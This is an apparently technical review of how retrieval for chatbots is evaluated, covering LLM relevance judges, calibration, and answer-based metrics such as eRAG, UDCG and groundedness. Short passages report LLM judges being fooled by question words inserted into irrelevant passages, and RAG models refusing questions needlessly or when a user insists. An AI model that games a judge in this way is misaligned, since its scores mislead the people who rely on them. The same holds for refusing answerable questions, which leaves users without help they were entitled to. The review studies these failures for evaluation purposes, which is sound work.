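Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* that agreement on passages doesn't guarantee agreement on systems. They tested judges on two TREC collections of search conversations, where a question such as "And in February?" makes sense only in context. The judges saw a question rewritten to stand on its own, and in some versions also the conversation up to that point. On the full iKAT 23 collection, showing GPT-3.5 the conversation raised its agreement on passages (kappa on the five grades)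 from 0.14 to 0.20, but lowered its agreement on systems (tau) from 0.86 to 0.63.

They also trained two open models on part of the human labels and tested them on the rest. On a test set of 917 passages from iKAT 23, the results were:

| Judge | Kappa, relevant or not | Kappa, five grades | Tau between system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with one example | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5, trained on human labels | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
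| Llama 3.1, trained on human labels | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1, trained, with the conversation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The judge with the highest kappa against human labels on single passages produced the worst ranking of retrievers, and Flan-T5, with a much lower kappa, produced the best. Some of these differences are probably noise, given 28 systems and so few passages.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried using a judge to grade only the passages that people hadn't labelled. This is risky with a lenient judge, because a new retriever has more unlabelled passages than the old ones and so gets more of the generous grades. With GPT-3.5, systems with more unlabelled passages moved further from their true positions in the ranking. They advise regrading everything with GPT-3.5 in that case, so that the same judge grades all systems. Filling the gaps with an untrained Llama 3.1 disturbed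 the ranking much less, even though its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02 to 0.06. This may be because its grades hardly varied, but the study doesn't establish this.

### The TREC evaluations of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, TREC received 46 sets of retrieval results, and NIST assessors labelled passages for 22 requests. As in 2024, the ranking of these sets based on the models' labels, this time from five models, was close to the ranking based on human labels for overall scores, but much less close for single requests.

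The models' labels and the human labels put the same ten systems at the top on nDCG over the first 30 passages, with the same two in first and second place. But the order of the ten differs a lot. Tau between the two orders is 0.51, and the system ranked fourth with human labels ranked eighth with the models' labels. The ten systems' human scores are close together (0.69 for the first and 0.63 for the tenth), so another group of people might have ordered them differently too. On iKAT 23, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that a model's labels put the ten best systems in exactly the same order as human labels did.

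The official retrieval scores at TREC 2026 RAG counted a document as relevant if its UMBRELA grade was at least 2. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that ran UMBRELA's prompt on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-14B, and kept a document if either model graded it 2 or higher. Its official precision was 0.455, so more than half of the documents it kept were not relevant under the official labels.

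UMBRELA's grades evidently depend heavily on the model that runs the prompt. Irankhah and colleagues compared three judges on the 2025 requests, over 26,341 pairs of grades. Two judges gave exactly the same grade 38 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Ministral gave 75.9 percent of documents a 2 or more, and GPT-5.5 gave 49.4 percent of them a 2 or more. A precision score from an LLM judge therefore means little unless the report names the model, and scores from different judges aren't comparable.

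### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Ian Soboroff of NIST, the first author of the 2001 paper, wrote *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025), and Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz wrote *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2025). Soboroff also co-wrote the 2024 TREC study, which concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual labels for comparing systems' overall scores. Part of the disagreement is about what the labels are for. The TREC studies test whether an LLM judge would have ranked existing systems correctly, while the critics worry more about what happens once developers build systems with the same models that grade them.

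A retriever that uses a language model to pick passages will tend to agree with a judge built on a similar model and share its mistakes. Irankhah and colleagues' tests contain a small example of this. Their system ordered documents by a score in which Qwen3.5-9B's grades had the largest weight, and then GPT-5.6 Sol reordered the top 30. The reordering raised nDCG over the top ten from 0.574 to 0.627 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but lowered it from 0.635 to 0.620 with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. Each judge gave the higher score to the list that its own model or a related one had shaped. The test had only 22 requests, so this result is only suggestive.

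Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, trained a retriever on the passages their AI research agents kept. On new requests, with the agents' own choices as the labels, nDCG rose from 0.751 to 0.793. On requests from 2025, with labels from three judges, it rose only from 0.713 to 0.720. The two tests differ in other ways, but a team that ran only the first would have expected a much bigger improvement than the second showed.

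A retrieval system can also earn higher scores from a language model judge without retrieving better passages. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues cite an experiment by Alaofi and colleagues (2024), in which randomly inserting words from the question into irrelevant passages led language models to label them relevant. A company's document collection can already contain similar passages, such as a page of frequently asked questions with the answers missing. A developer who keeps whichever retriever the judge scores highest will gradually select for retrievers that return such passages.

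The third objection is that a lenient judge, or one that uses whole-number grades, gives many passages the same grade, so the best retrievers differ by very little. The 2025 TREC results fit this objection, since the models' labels identified the top group but ordered the systems within it differently. This is a problem because a team choosing between two retrievers has usually discarded the bad ones already.

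Human labels have problems too. For the question "what is the daily life of thai people", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag, and UMBRELA gave it a 0. For a question about cancer rates on the "east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. Only one person labelled each question, so Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues couldn't compare the gap between UMBRELA and the assessors with the gap between two assessors. Without that comparison, a kappa of 0.35 is hard to interpret.

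They also tested two compromises, in which UMBRELA either removed the passages it graded irrelevant or gave assessors its grades to correct. Neither brought the rankings closer together, but each method covered a different set of questions, so small differences are hard to see.

### Calibration, audits and several judges

The usual reply to these objections is to keep people involved, but on a small sample. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each level of relevance. The probabilities were too high. Of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 on questions from TREC's 2021 test, people considered only 66 percent relevant. Lin then fitted a correction with two adjustable numbers to 2,257 human-labelled pairs from the 2019 test, and it removed much of the error on the 2021 questions too. A common form of such a correction is

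p′ = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where p is the model's probability, p′ the corrected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With a = 0.3 and b = 0, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66.

Corrected probabilities can also determine how many passages to use for each question. Lin chose the cut-off with the highest expected F1, which did better than always taking the top ten. But the correction never changes the order of the passages, so it fixes a judge's overconfidence but not its misreadings.

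The human sample has to include passages from every retriever in the comparison, because the judge's error rates may differ between retrievers. Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of the passages from a company's current retriever. People check a sample and find that 66 percent of the accepted passages and 10 percent of the rejected ones are relevant. The retriever's true precision is then about 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.44. The judge accepts 70 percent of a new retriever's passages, and the same correction would give a precision of 0.49. But if the new retriever often fetches passages that merely repeat the question's words, perhaps only 50 percent of its accepted passages are relevant. Its precision is then 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.38, lower than the current retriever's.

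Auditors can also try to fool the judge by inserting words from the question into passages it rejected and checking whether the grades rise. This test takes an afternoon and would catch the weakness that Alaofi and colleagues found.

Using several judges from different developers makes it harder for a system to benefit from one model's habits. But averaging their grades hides the disagreement between them, so it is better to compute a separate ranking for each judge. If the two best retrievers swap places when the judge changes, as the two lists did in Irankhah and colleagues' tests, people should decide which is better. Models also share errors, as they did on the ambiguous database questions, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right.

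The same problem affects judges of whole answers. Zendel and colleagues compared their system with a baseline on 20 requests. Their system won 17.5 percent of the comparisons when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra and 45 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Human judgments also varied. In the official 2026 evaluation, the assessors preferred one of the team's systems when they judged answers as a whole, and another when they used a list of facts to judge answers to a second batch of requests.

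### Cohere's calibrated metric

Cohere, a company that sells search models, published its own solution in September 2026. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, all of them at Cohere, aim to fix the coarse grades that make good retrievers hard to separate. The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads ten passages at a time and scores them against each other. From many such rounds, the program computes one score θ per passage, such that the chance of passage 1 beating passage 2 is σ(θ₁ − θ₂). This gives a fine ordering for each question, but the scores for different questions aren't comparable.
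2. The model answers five yes/no questions about each passage, from easy to hard. They ask whether it is on the topic, has useful information, discusses the particular thing in the question, answers the question directly and treats it in depth.
3. The program uses those answers to put all the questions on one scale. It assumes that the chance of a yes on criterion c is σ(γ × (τθ + α − β)), where β is how hard the criterion is and γ is how sharply it separates good passages from bad. Each question has its own τ and α, which stretch and shift its scores.

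A passage's relevance is the average of its five probabilities of a yes, weighted by γ. This value replaces the grade in nDCG. On one group of test sets, a passage with a 50% chance of counting as a direct answer got a relevance of 0.69, and one with a 50% chance of being on topic got 0.22.

"Calibrated" here means comparable between questions. Lin adjusted scores to match human labels, but this method uses human labels only to check the scores. For the check, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 passages without knowing which system had retrieved them. When the annotators found one passage useful and another not, the new scores ranked the useful one higher 91 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the test sets' own labels. Those labels are sparse and often wrong. The annotators found 28 percent of the passages without a positive label useful, and 38 percent of the passages with one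 not useful.

The annotators also judged which of two rerankers (models that reorder a retriever's results) had the better top five. In 185 comparisons, only one of the two metrics agreed with the annotators. It was Cohere's in 72 percent of these, compared with about 53 percent expected by chance. When the new metric scored two rerankers less than 0.02 apart, its choice was no better than a coin toss, and Schmidt and colleagues treat such gaps as ties.

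They also tested for circularity. Two rerankers from another company, ZeroEntropy, rose from 14th and 13th place to first and second under the new metric. Both models were trained on language models' preferences, so the rise could have been due to bias in the metric. But in 66 comparisons where the new metric favoured a ZeroEntropy model and the old labels favoured its rival, the annotators preferred the ZeroEntropy model in 79 percent.

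This is better evidence than most judges have, and Cohere has released the code and the human grades. But Cohere is reporting on its own method, and it sells two of the 14 rerankers in the test. The annotators' questions were also designed to resemble the five criteria, which probably helped the new metric. Cohere's announcement, *RCP-nDCG@10*, adds that the company has optimised its next generation of search models against the metric. Schmidt and colleagues advise testing models trained on these scores with other labels. The human check included the older Rerank 4 models, so buyers of the newer ones would need further human grades to know whether those models retrieve better passages or only score better with the judge.

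## Scoring passages by their effect on the answer

An LLM judge predicts whether a passage would help answer a question. A grader can test this directly by giving the passage to the chatbot's own generator and checking the answer against a reference answer.

### One passage at a time

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced the standard version of this test, eRAG:

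1. Run the retriever and keep its list of passages.
2. Give the generator the question with only one passage from the list, and record the answer. Repeat for every passage.
3. Score each answer against the reference answer, using whatever measure suits the task, such as exact match.
4. Use that score as the passage's relevance label.
5. Compute an ordinary metric, such as precision or nDCG, from the labels.

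The label of passage d for question q is

label(d) = E(M(q, {d}), y)

where M is the generator, y is the reference answer and E is the scoring measure.

Suppose a user asks when branch F reopened, and the reference answer is "20 March". The retriever returns three passages:

| Position | Passage | Answer from this passage alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closure notice | 6 March | 0 |
| 2 | Newsletter | Not stated | 0 |
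| 3 | Reopening notice | 20 March | 1 |

Only one of the three passages is useful, so precision is 1/3. That passage is ranked third, where it counts half, so nDCG is 0.5. If the scoring measure gives fractional labels, precision is the average label.

Salemi and Zamani checked whether these scores predict the quality of the final answer, which the generator writes from all the passages together. Their generator was T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, and it received 50 passages per question. They computed Kendall's tau between the retrieval score and the answer score for five public test sets. These are the best values for each kind of label, with a keyword search as the retriever:

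| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER (fact checking) | Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Human labels | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| LLM judge (Mistral 7B) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The gap is large, but part of it probably has little to do with retrieval. The human labels mark whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage of a marked page as relevant, including those that don't contain the answer. The correlation also seems to be computed across questions, not retrievers. Some questions are so easy that the generator answers them correctly whatever it reads. For these questions, every passage gets a label of 1 and the final answer is also correct, which raises tau without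 showing that the retriever helped.

The correlation fell as the number of passages grew, because eRAG labels each passage separately while the generator combines them. It was somewhat higher for a generator that reads each passage separately before combining them than for one that reads all the passages in a single prompt, as chatbots usually do.

### Comparing with ideal passages

Another way is to score the whole set of retrieved passages at once. *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems* (Alinejad, Kumar and Vahdat, 2024) has the generator answer each question twice, once from the retrieved passages and once from passages known to be right. A language model then judges whether the two answers match, yes or no. The retriever's score is the share of questions with a yes.

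The ideal passages for the question of why branch F sold so little in March would include the memo about online orders. The retrieved passages don't, so the answers generated from the two sets differ and the retriever fails on this question. Alinejad and colleagues suggest a finer scale than yes or no for fields such as law and medicine, where details matter.

They tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT-Turbo as generators on 2,889 questions from Natural Questions, which Google users had typed into its search engine. The table gives the retriever's recall, its score by the new method, and the share of correct answers:

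| Passages retrieved | Recall | Match with the answer from ideal passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.865 | 0.786 | 0.796 |

Retrieving ten passages instead of five raised recall by seven points but correct answers by only two, and the new score rose about as much as correct answers did. Alinejad and colleagues report the score's correlation with recall, which was 0.44 to 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.43 to 0.55 for ChatGPT-Turbo, but not its correlation with answer quality. The score's average is unsurprisingly close to average answer accuracy, since the score itself measures answer accuracy against a reference answer that the generator wrote.

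The method still requires some labelling, because someone must identify the ideal passages. A test set generated from passages already has an ideal passage for each question. The generator can also fail on an ideal passage, for instance when the answer is in a badly converted table. If it makes the same mistake with the ideal and the retrieved passages, the answers match and the retriever gets full credit. Some questions also have several correct answers. Two actors played Scotty Baldwin's father on *General Hospital*, so if the ideal answer names only one, an answer that names the other would look wrong. To reduce this problem, Alinejad and colleagues generated each ideal answer three times.

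One of their cases shows why the whole set of retrieved passages matters. The question was where in Africa most of the oil and gas is. The retriever found the right passage, about Nigeria and its delta basin, but also one about the Horn of Africa, and the generator answered "Nigeria, Horn of Africa". Recall was perfect. eRAG would probably have given the right passage a 1 and the misleading one a 0, the same score as a harmless, irrelevant passage.

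### Subtracting the harm

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, measured how much such distracting passages lower accuracy. They gave six generators one passage with the answer and four without it. In one version the four were weak distractors, which rarely led the generator to answer, and in the other they were strong ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with strong distractors, although precision and nDCG give both versions the same score. Qwen 7B fell from 87.8 to 78.7 percent, and even Llama 70B from 90.3 to 83.5.

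Their metric, UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), therefore lets a passage have a negative value. The generator has instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the grader reads off the probability that it does so. The value of passage p for question q is

u(q, p) = R × (1 − P(no response | q, p))

where R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The score for k passages is

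UDCG = σ( (1/k) × Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) × Σ u⁻ )

Here u⁺ are the positive values, u⁻ are the negative ones, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and γ is a weight that Trappolini and colleagues set to 1/3.

Suppose the generator would answer the reopening question with probability 0.95 from the reopening notice, 0.60 from the closure notice (giving the wrong date, 6 March) and 0.10 from the newsletter, so the passages' values are 0.95, −0.60 and −0.10. The sum inside σ is 0.95/3 − (1/3) × 0.70/3 = 0.24, so UDCG is 0.56. If the retriever had returned a delivery rota with a value of −0.02 instead of the closure notice, UDCG would be 0.58, while precision would be 1/3 either way. The UDCG scores are close because with γ = 1/3 the formula can only produce values between 0.42 and 0.73. The scores are useful for comparing retrievers but don't mean much as percentages.

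To test the metric, Trappolini and colleagues built ten random sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by the answers they produced, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last, and computed the Spearman correlation with each metric's ranking. The table averages their results over five sets of questions:

| Generator | eRAG | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
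| Llama 3B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama 70B | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

UDCG has the highest average correlation for every generator. It leads nDCG by about 0.10 on average, or 18 percent, although the paper puts the lead at 36 percent. It leads plain precision by less, about 0.06. Most of the lead over precision comes from using a probability instead of a yes-or-no label, since dropping the distracting passages from the formula lowered the correlation by only about 4 percent. A version that also learned a weight for each position in the prompt did no better, which supports Dallaire's argument that a score for a generator should not depend on passage order.

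eRAG, the best method in its own paper, comes last here. Trappolini and colleagues scored its single-passage answers with ROUGE-L, which says little about whether a short answer is right. They also compared sets of passages for the same question, so eRAG no longer gained from easy questions. And they counted an answer as correct only if its passages included one that an LLM judge had labelled relevant. UDCG, precision and nDCG all use those labels and eRAG doesn't, so the test favoured the other three.

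The clearest benefit of UDCG's values was fewer wrong answers. Trappolini and colleagues picked the best five of 25 passages for each question, either by ordinary relevance labels or by u. With Llama 70B, choosing by u instead of the labels cut wrong answers from 9.5 to 3.0 percent, mainly because the generator refused more often. Correct answers rose only from 78.4 to 80.2 percent. For a chatbot that quotes dates and prices, the extra refusals are better than wrong answers.

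The metric needs the generator's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and a person or program still has to decide whether each passage contains the answer. It also assumes that a passage with the answer never misleads, but a notice that gives both the planned and actual reopening dates can.

### Better rankings without better answers

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, compared nDCG with answer quality on 2,724 items from Natural Questions. A keyword search fetched five passages for each question. Seven methods then reordered or filtered them, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote an answer from either the first passage or all that remained. Answer quality was token F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. Four of the methods were:

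| Method | nDCG, 1 passage | Answer F1, 1 passage | nDCG, up to 5 | Answer F1, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Trained relevance model (cross-encoder) | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| IGP, loose filter | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| IGP, strict filter | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

The strict filter produces the best answers despite having the lowest nDCG. Across all seven methods, the Spearman correlation between nDCG and F1, calculated from these results, is about 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with up to five.

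The negative correlation is weak evidence that better rankings lead to worse answers. Without the two IGP methods, which are Song and colleagues' own, the correlation is 0.9 with one passage, so better rankings did go with better answers. With five passages it is −0.3, but there the other methods all gave the generator the same five passages in different orders. Their F1 scores barely varied, ranging from 0.2295 to 0.2329. The nDCG values are also very low, possibly in part because the relevance labels come from a different test collection than the passages.

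IGP (Information Gain Pruning) measures how unsure the generator is at each word of its answer, with and without a given passage, and drops passages that don't reduce the uncertainty enough. With one passage allowed, the strict filter cut the average prompt on Natural Questions from 216 to 104 tokens. Since the passages are all about 100 words long, the generator must have answered many questions with no passage at all. An empty list scores 0 on nDCG, but it can lead to a better answer than a poor passage would.

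IGP needs no reference answer, so a team could run it on live questions. But it measures the generator's confidence, which can be high when the answer is wrong. An old notice that branch F will reopen on 20 March would make the generator very sure of a date that the company has since changed. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) tested several reference-free scores on questions where retrieved passages sometimes led to a wrong answer and random passages to a correct one. All of the scores correlated positively with which prompt gave the right answer, though the best explained only part of the difference.

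Relevance labels predict answer quality when the retrievers differ enough. Samuel and colleagues compared set-ups ranging from plain keyword search to strong rerankers, with Llama-70B as the generator. On their shorter questions, the Pearson correlation between average nDCG from human labels and the share of facts that appeared in the answers was 0.51 to 0.91, depending on how the chatbot searched. A team can probably trust nDCG when replacing a keyword search, but should look at the answers when choosing between two good rerankers that return nearly the same passages.

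### Passages that work only together

eRAG gives a label of 0 to the notice with branch F's closing date and to the notice that mentions two weeks of repairs, although the reopening date can be worked out from the two together. A retriever that finds both therefore scores no better than one that finds neither.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured a similar effect on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from different passages. It used a model to estimate the probability that a text supports a statement. The average probability was 0.10 for one of the right passages and 0.56 for a pair. These scores measure support for an answer, not the answers a generator produces, but a generator given only one of the two passages lacks the same information.

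*Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) describes a retriever that scores whole sets of passages. This improved retrieval on three such question sets, but worked best when combined with scores for single passages. A grader could do something similar by giving the generator the full set, then removing one passage at a time and checking whether the answer becomes wrong. That would credit both notices about the repairs, but not passages that repeat each other. If the closure notice and the newsletter both mention the burst pipe, removing either one leaves the answer correct, so both would get 0. Running both tests distinguishes the two cases.

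### Facts the generator already knows

A generator that learned a fact in training can answer correctly even when given an irrelevant passage, as long as the passage doesn't mislead it, and eRAG would then label that passage useful. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how common this could be. Without any passages, four open models correctly answered 59 to 76 percent of TriviaQA questions, 25 to 36 percent of Natural Questions, and 17 to 21 percent of a set from Bing's search logs.

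Their remedy is to subtract the result without a passage:

u(d) = Acc(M(q, d)) − Acc(M(q, ∅))

Acc is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and ∅ means no passage. A passage scores 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The delivery rota no longer gets credit, but an excellent passage about a fact the generator already knows also scores 0. That is a drawback if the chatbot has to cite its source.

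Private data largely avoids the problem, since public models haven't been trained on facts such as when branch F reopened. For public facts, another option is to report accuracy separately for questions where the retriever found all the evidence, as *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) does. Correct answers to the remaining questions then don't count in the retriever's favour.

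### One set of labels per generator

Zhang and colleagues compared the passages that were useful to Llama 3.1 8B with those useful to three sizes of Qwen3. The useful passages overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. On average, only about half of the passages that people had marked as right were useful to a model. The rest were not useful because the model either could already answer without them or couldn't get the answer out of them. The passages that a model failed to use tended to contain wording that was less predictable to it.

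Each model answered best from its own list of useful passages. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy was 80.3 percent with its own list and 70.5 percent with the human-marked passages. This comparison is partly circular, because a passage is listed only if the model has already answered correctly with it. Models also did worse with another model's list than with the human-marked passages, which is more telling. But even this gap may be partly an artefact, because a model's list is empty for any question it can answer alone, and so may not help a second model that doesn't know the answer.

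When a company changes its chatbot's model, it should recompute the labels before comparing retrievers. With 200 questions and 20 passages per question, this takes 4,000 calls to the generator, plus 200 if each label subtracts the score of the answer given without a passage. But the calls are short, and the grader can store the labels, so grading a retriever that returns the same passages in a new order requires no more calls.

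Salemi and Zamani found that 50 short prompts took less computing time than one prompt with 50 passages, because a language model's work can grow with the square of the prompt length. On Natural Questions, eRAG took 351 seconds and the full prompts took 918. A team that pays a commercial service by the token wouldn't save money, because it sends the same passages either way and repeats the question with each one. UDCG needs less computation because it uses only the probabilities for the first token of each reply.

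### Wording comes back through the answer

UDCG and IGP use the generator's probabilities and never compare its answer with a reference. eRAG and Zhang and colleagues' score do, so flaws in wording metrics can distort their passage labels. Suppose the reference is "20 March" and a passage leads the generator to write "Branch F reopened on 20 March". Token F1 is 0.5, because only two of the six words are in the reference. A passage that leads to the wrong answer "27 March" also gets 0.5, because one of the answer's two words matches. A passage that leads to just "20 March" gets 1.

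*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that F1 inflated the results of methods that write short, template-like answers, so it instead checked whether the reference answer occurs anywhere in the reply. That check accepts the full sentence and rejects "27 March". It still rejects correct answers in other forms, such as "PSG" for "Paris Saint-Germain", an example from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025). An LLM judge, as in Alinejad and colleagues' method, handles both, but it adds a model call for each answer and has to be checked against human judgments.

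Short factual questions with a list of accepted answers keep these errors small. For an open question, such as why branch F sold less in March, a single passage rarely supports the whole answer, and a score based on the answer's wording would be mostly noise. Checking the passages for each of the four facts takes less work and doesn't depend on how the generator phrases its reply.

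## When the right data still leads to a wrong answer

The metrics for retrieved data don't evaluate the chatbot's final reply. eRAG does run the generator, but only to grade single passages. Suppose the branch chatbot runs the correct query and gets sales figures of 80 for A, 62 for B, 55 for C and 51 for D. Execution accuracy is 1, even if the reply swaps two of the figures or says that no sales data is available.

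Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, measured how much replies can vary when the retrieved data stays the same. They used 108 questions about chats that real people had over 21 days. Each question needed about three messages to answer, on average. They saved the ten messages their retriever picked for each question and ran the same generator on them with two sets of instructions. The first set asked for the shortest possible answer, and the second allowed one brief reason with citations.

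An LLM judge accepted 62.0 percent of the replies under the first set and 55.6 percent under the second. The second set produced more fully correct answers (36 against 32), but the generator wrongly refused 10 questions instead of 6, and the judge accepted fewer of its other refusals as justified. Any score based on the retrieved messages would be the same for both runs.

### What goes wrong after retrieval

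The generator can miscopy a figure. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, the Chicago crime study, only 47 percent of the replies to questions whose result was a single number repeated that number exactly, though some of the others may only have rounded it. The generator also received only the first ten rows of each result, so its summaries left out the rest of any longer result. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) categorized 100 failed replies about software documentation. In a noticeable share, the generator had the relevant passage but got a command, a field name or a version number wrong. In others, it left out a condition or one part of the answer.

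The generator can also ignore the data and answer from memory. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) split questions into parts and traced how three models handled each one. The models used what they had learned in training instead of the retrieved evidence for 28.4 percent of the parts of medical questions and 42.3 percent of the parts of HotpotQA questions, which combine several facts.

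An earlier mistake in the conversation can have the same effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) gave four open models passages containing the right answers to questions they had answered wrongly without any evidence. Nemotron answered 73.2 percent correctly with the passages alone, 57.2 percent when its own wrong answer appeared earlier in the conversation as a confident statement, and 40.3 percent when a user insisted on the wrong answer. The confident statement barely affected the other three models, but gpt-oss fell from 94.9 to 82.4 percent when the user insisted, mostly because it refused to answer.

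Some replies add details that the data doesn't contain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial products, using some questions that their documents couldn't answer. The products answered between 0 and 98 percent of those questions, depending on their rules for declining.

The opposite error is a needless refusal. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that unhelpful passages can make a model refuse questions that it answers correctly without any passages. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 11 percent of one product's refusals came with citations, so the product had found usable evidence. A chatbot may also fail to reply at all. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start of 51 runs, and in 19 of them it kept searching until it reached its limit and then returned nothing.

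A reply can be right even though the data is wrong. If a user asks which branch sold the most in March and the query fetches February's sales, the chatbot will still answer correctly if the same branch led in both months. With documents, this usually happens because the model already knew the answer, as *IRB* (2026) found when the retriever fetched the wrong documents. Grading only the replies credits the retriever for these answers, while grading only the data marks the question as failed even though the reply was correct.

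### Groundedness

Groundedness checks the step from data to text. It works like context recall, but starts from the chatbot's reply instead of the reference answer. *WinSyn* (2026) prints the full instructions for its LLM judge:

1. Split the reply into separate claims.
2. Search the retrieved passages for evidence for each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, partly supported (there is related evidence, but it doesn't fully confirm the claim) or unsupported.
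4. Compute groundedness = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / all claims.

Suppose the chatbot has the closure notice, the newsletter and the reopening notice, and replies, "A burst pipe flooded branch F. It closed on 6 March and reopened on 27 March, and branch A took over its online orders." The passages support the burst pipe and the closing date. The reopening date in the notice is 20 March, so 27 March is unsupported. The notice mentions that online orders are back to normal without naming branch A, so the last claim is partly supported. Groundedness is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

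This formula gives the same 0 to a date that contradicts the notice and to a detail that no notice mentions. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) separates these cases in neighbourhood descriptions that models write from a short brief. It judges whether each claim could have come from the brief and whether it is correct. One description gave the wrong number of restaurants, although the brief says 79. It also named the neighbourhood, which was correct but not in the brief, and gave a number of stations that nothing supported. A single score would not distinguish a copying error, a fact from memory and an invention. *WinSyn* has its judge count common knowledge as supported, which lets some facts from memory through.

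A short reply can do well on groundedness even if it omits important facts. For example, "A burst pipe flooded branch F" scores 1. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this by adding recall. It checks briefings about motor races against complete data from the cars, so it can also count the facts a briefing should have stated but didn't, and it combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Database answers allow the same check because the result set is complete. A reply that gives the right sales for branches A, B and C but omits D has a precision of 1, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86. On 120 texts, the paper's score had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with an LLM judge's, which is only moderate agreement.

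If the chatbot cites its sources, the grader can check each claim against the source it cites. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) points out that a system can still score high by supporting its claims well from the wrong sources. The paper therefore multiplies the share of claims that are supported by the share of the right sources that the reply cites. A reply with 90 percent of its claims supported and half of the right sources cited gets 0.45.

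Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, measured groundedness in everyday web search. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated 171,264 conversations, and the team also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. They split the replies into claims and checked each against the pages the search had returned. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages the search returned but the reply didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any returned page.

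An LLM judge rated the factuality of ChatGPT's claims at 3.47 out of 5 when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only uncited pages did, and 2.84 when they were unsupported. So a grader should check claims against everything the chatbot fetched, because checking only the citations would mark many sound claims as made up. Amani and colleagues collected the page texts themselves, so some claims probably look unsupported because a page had changed or blocked the download.

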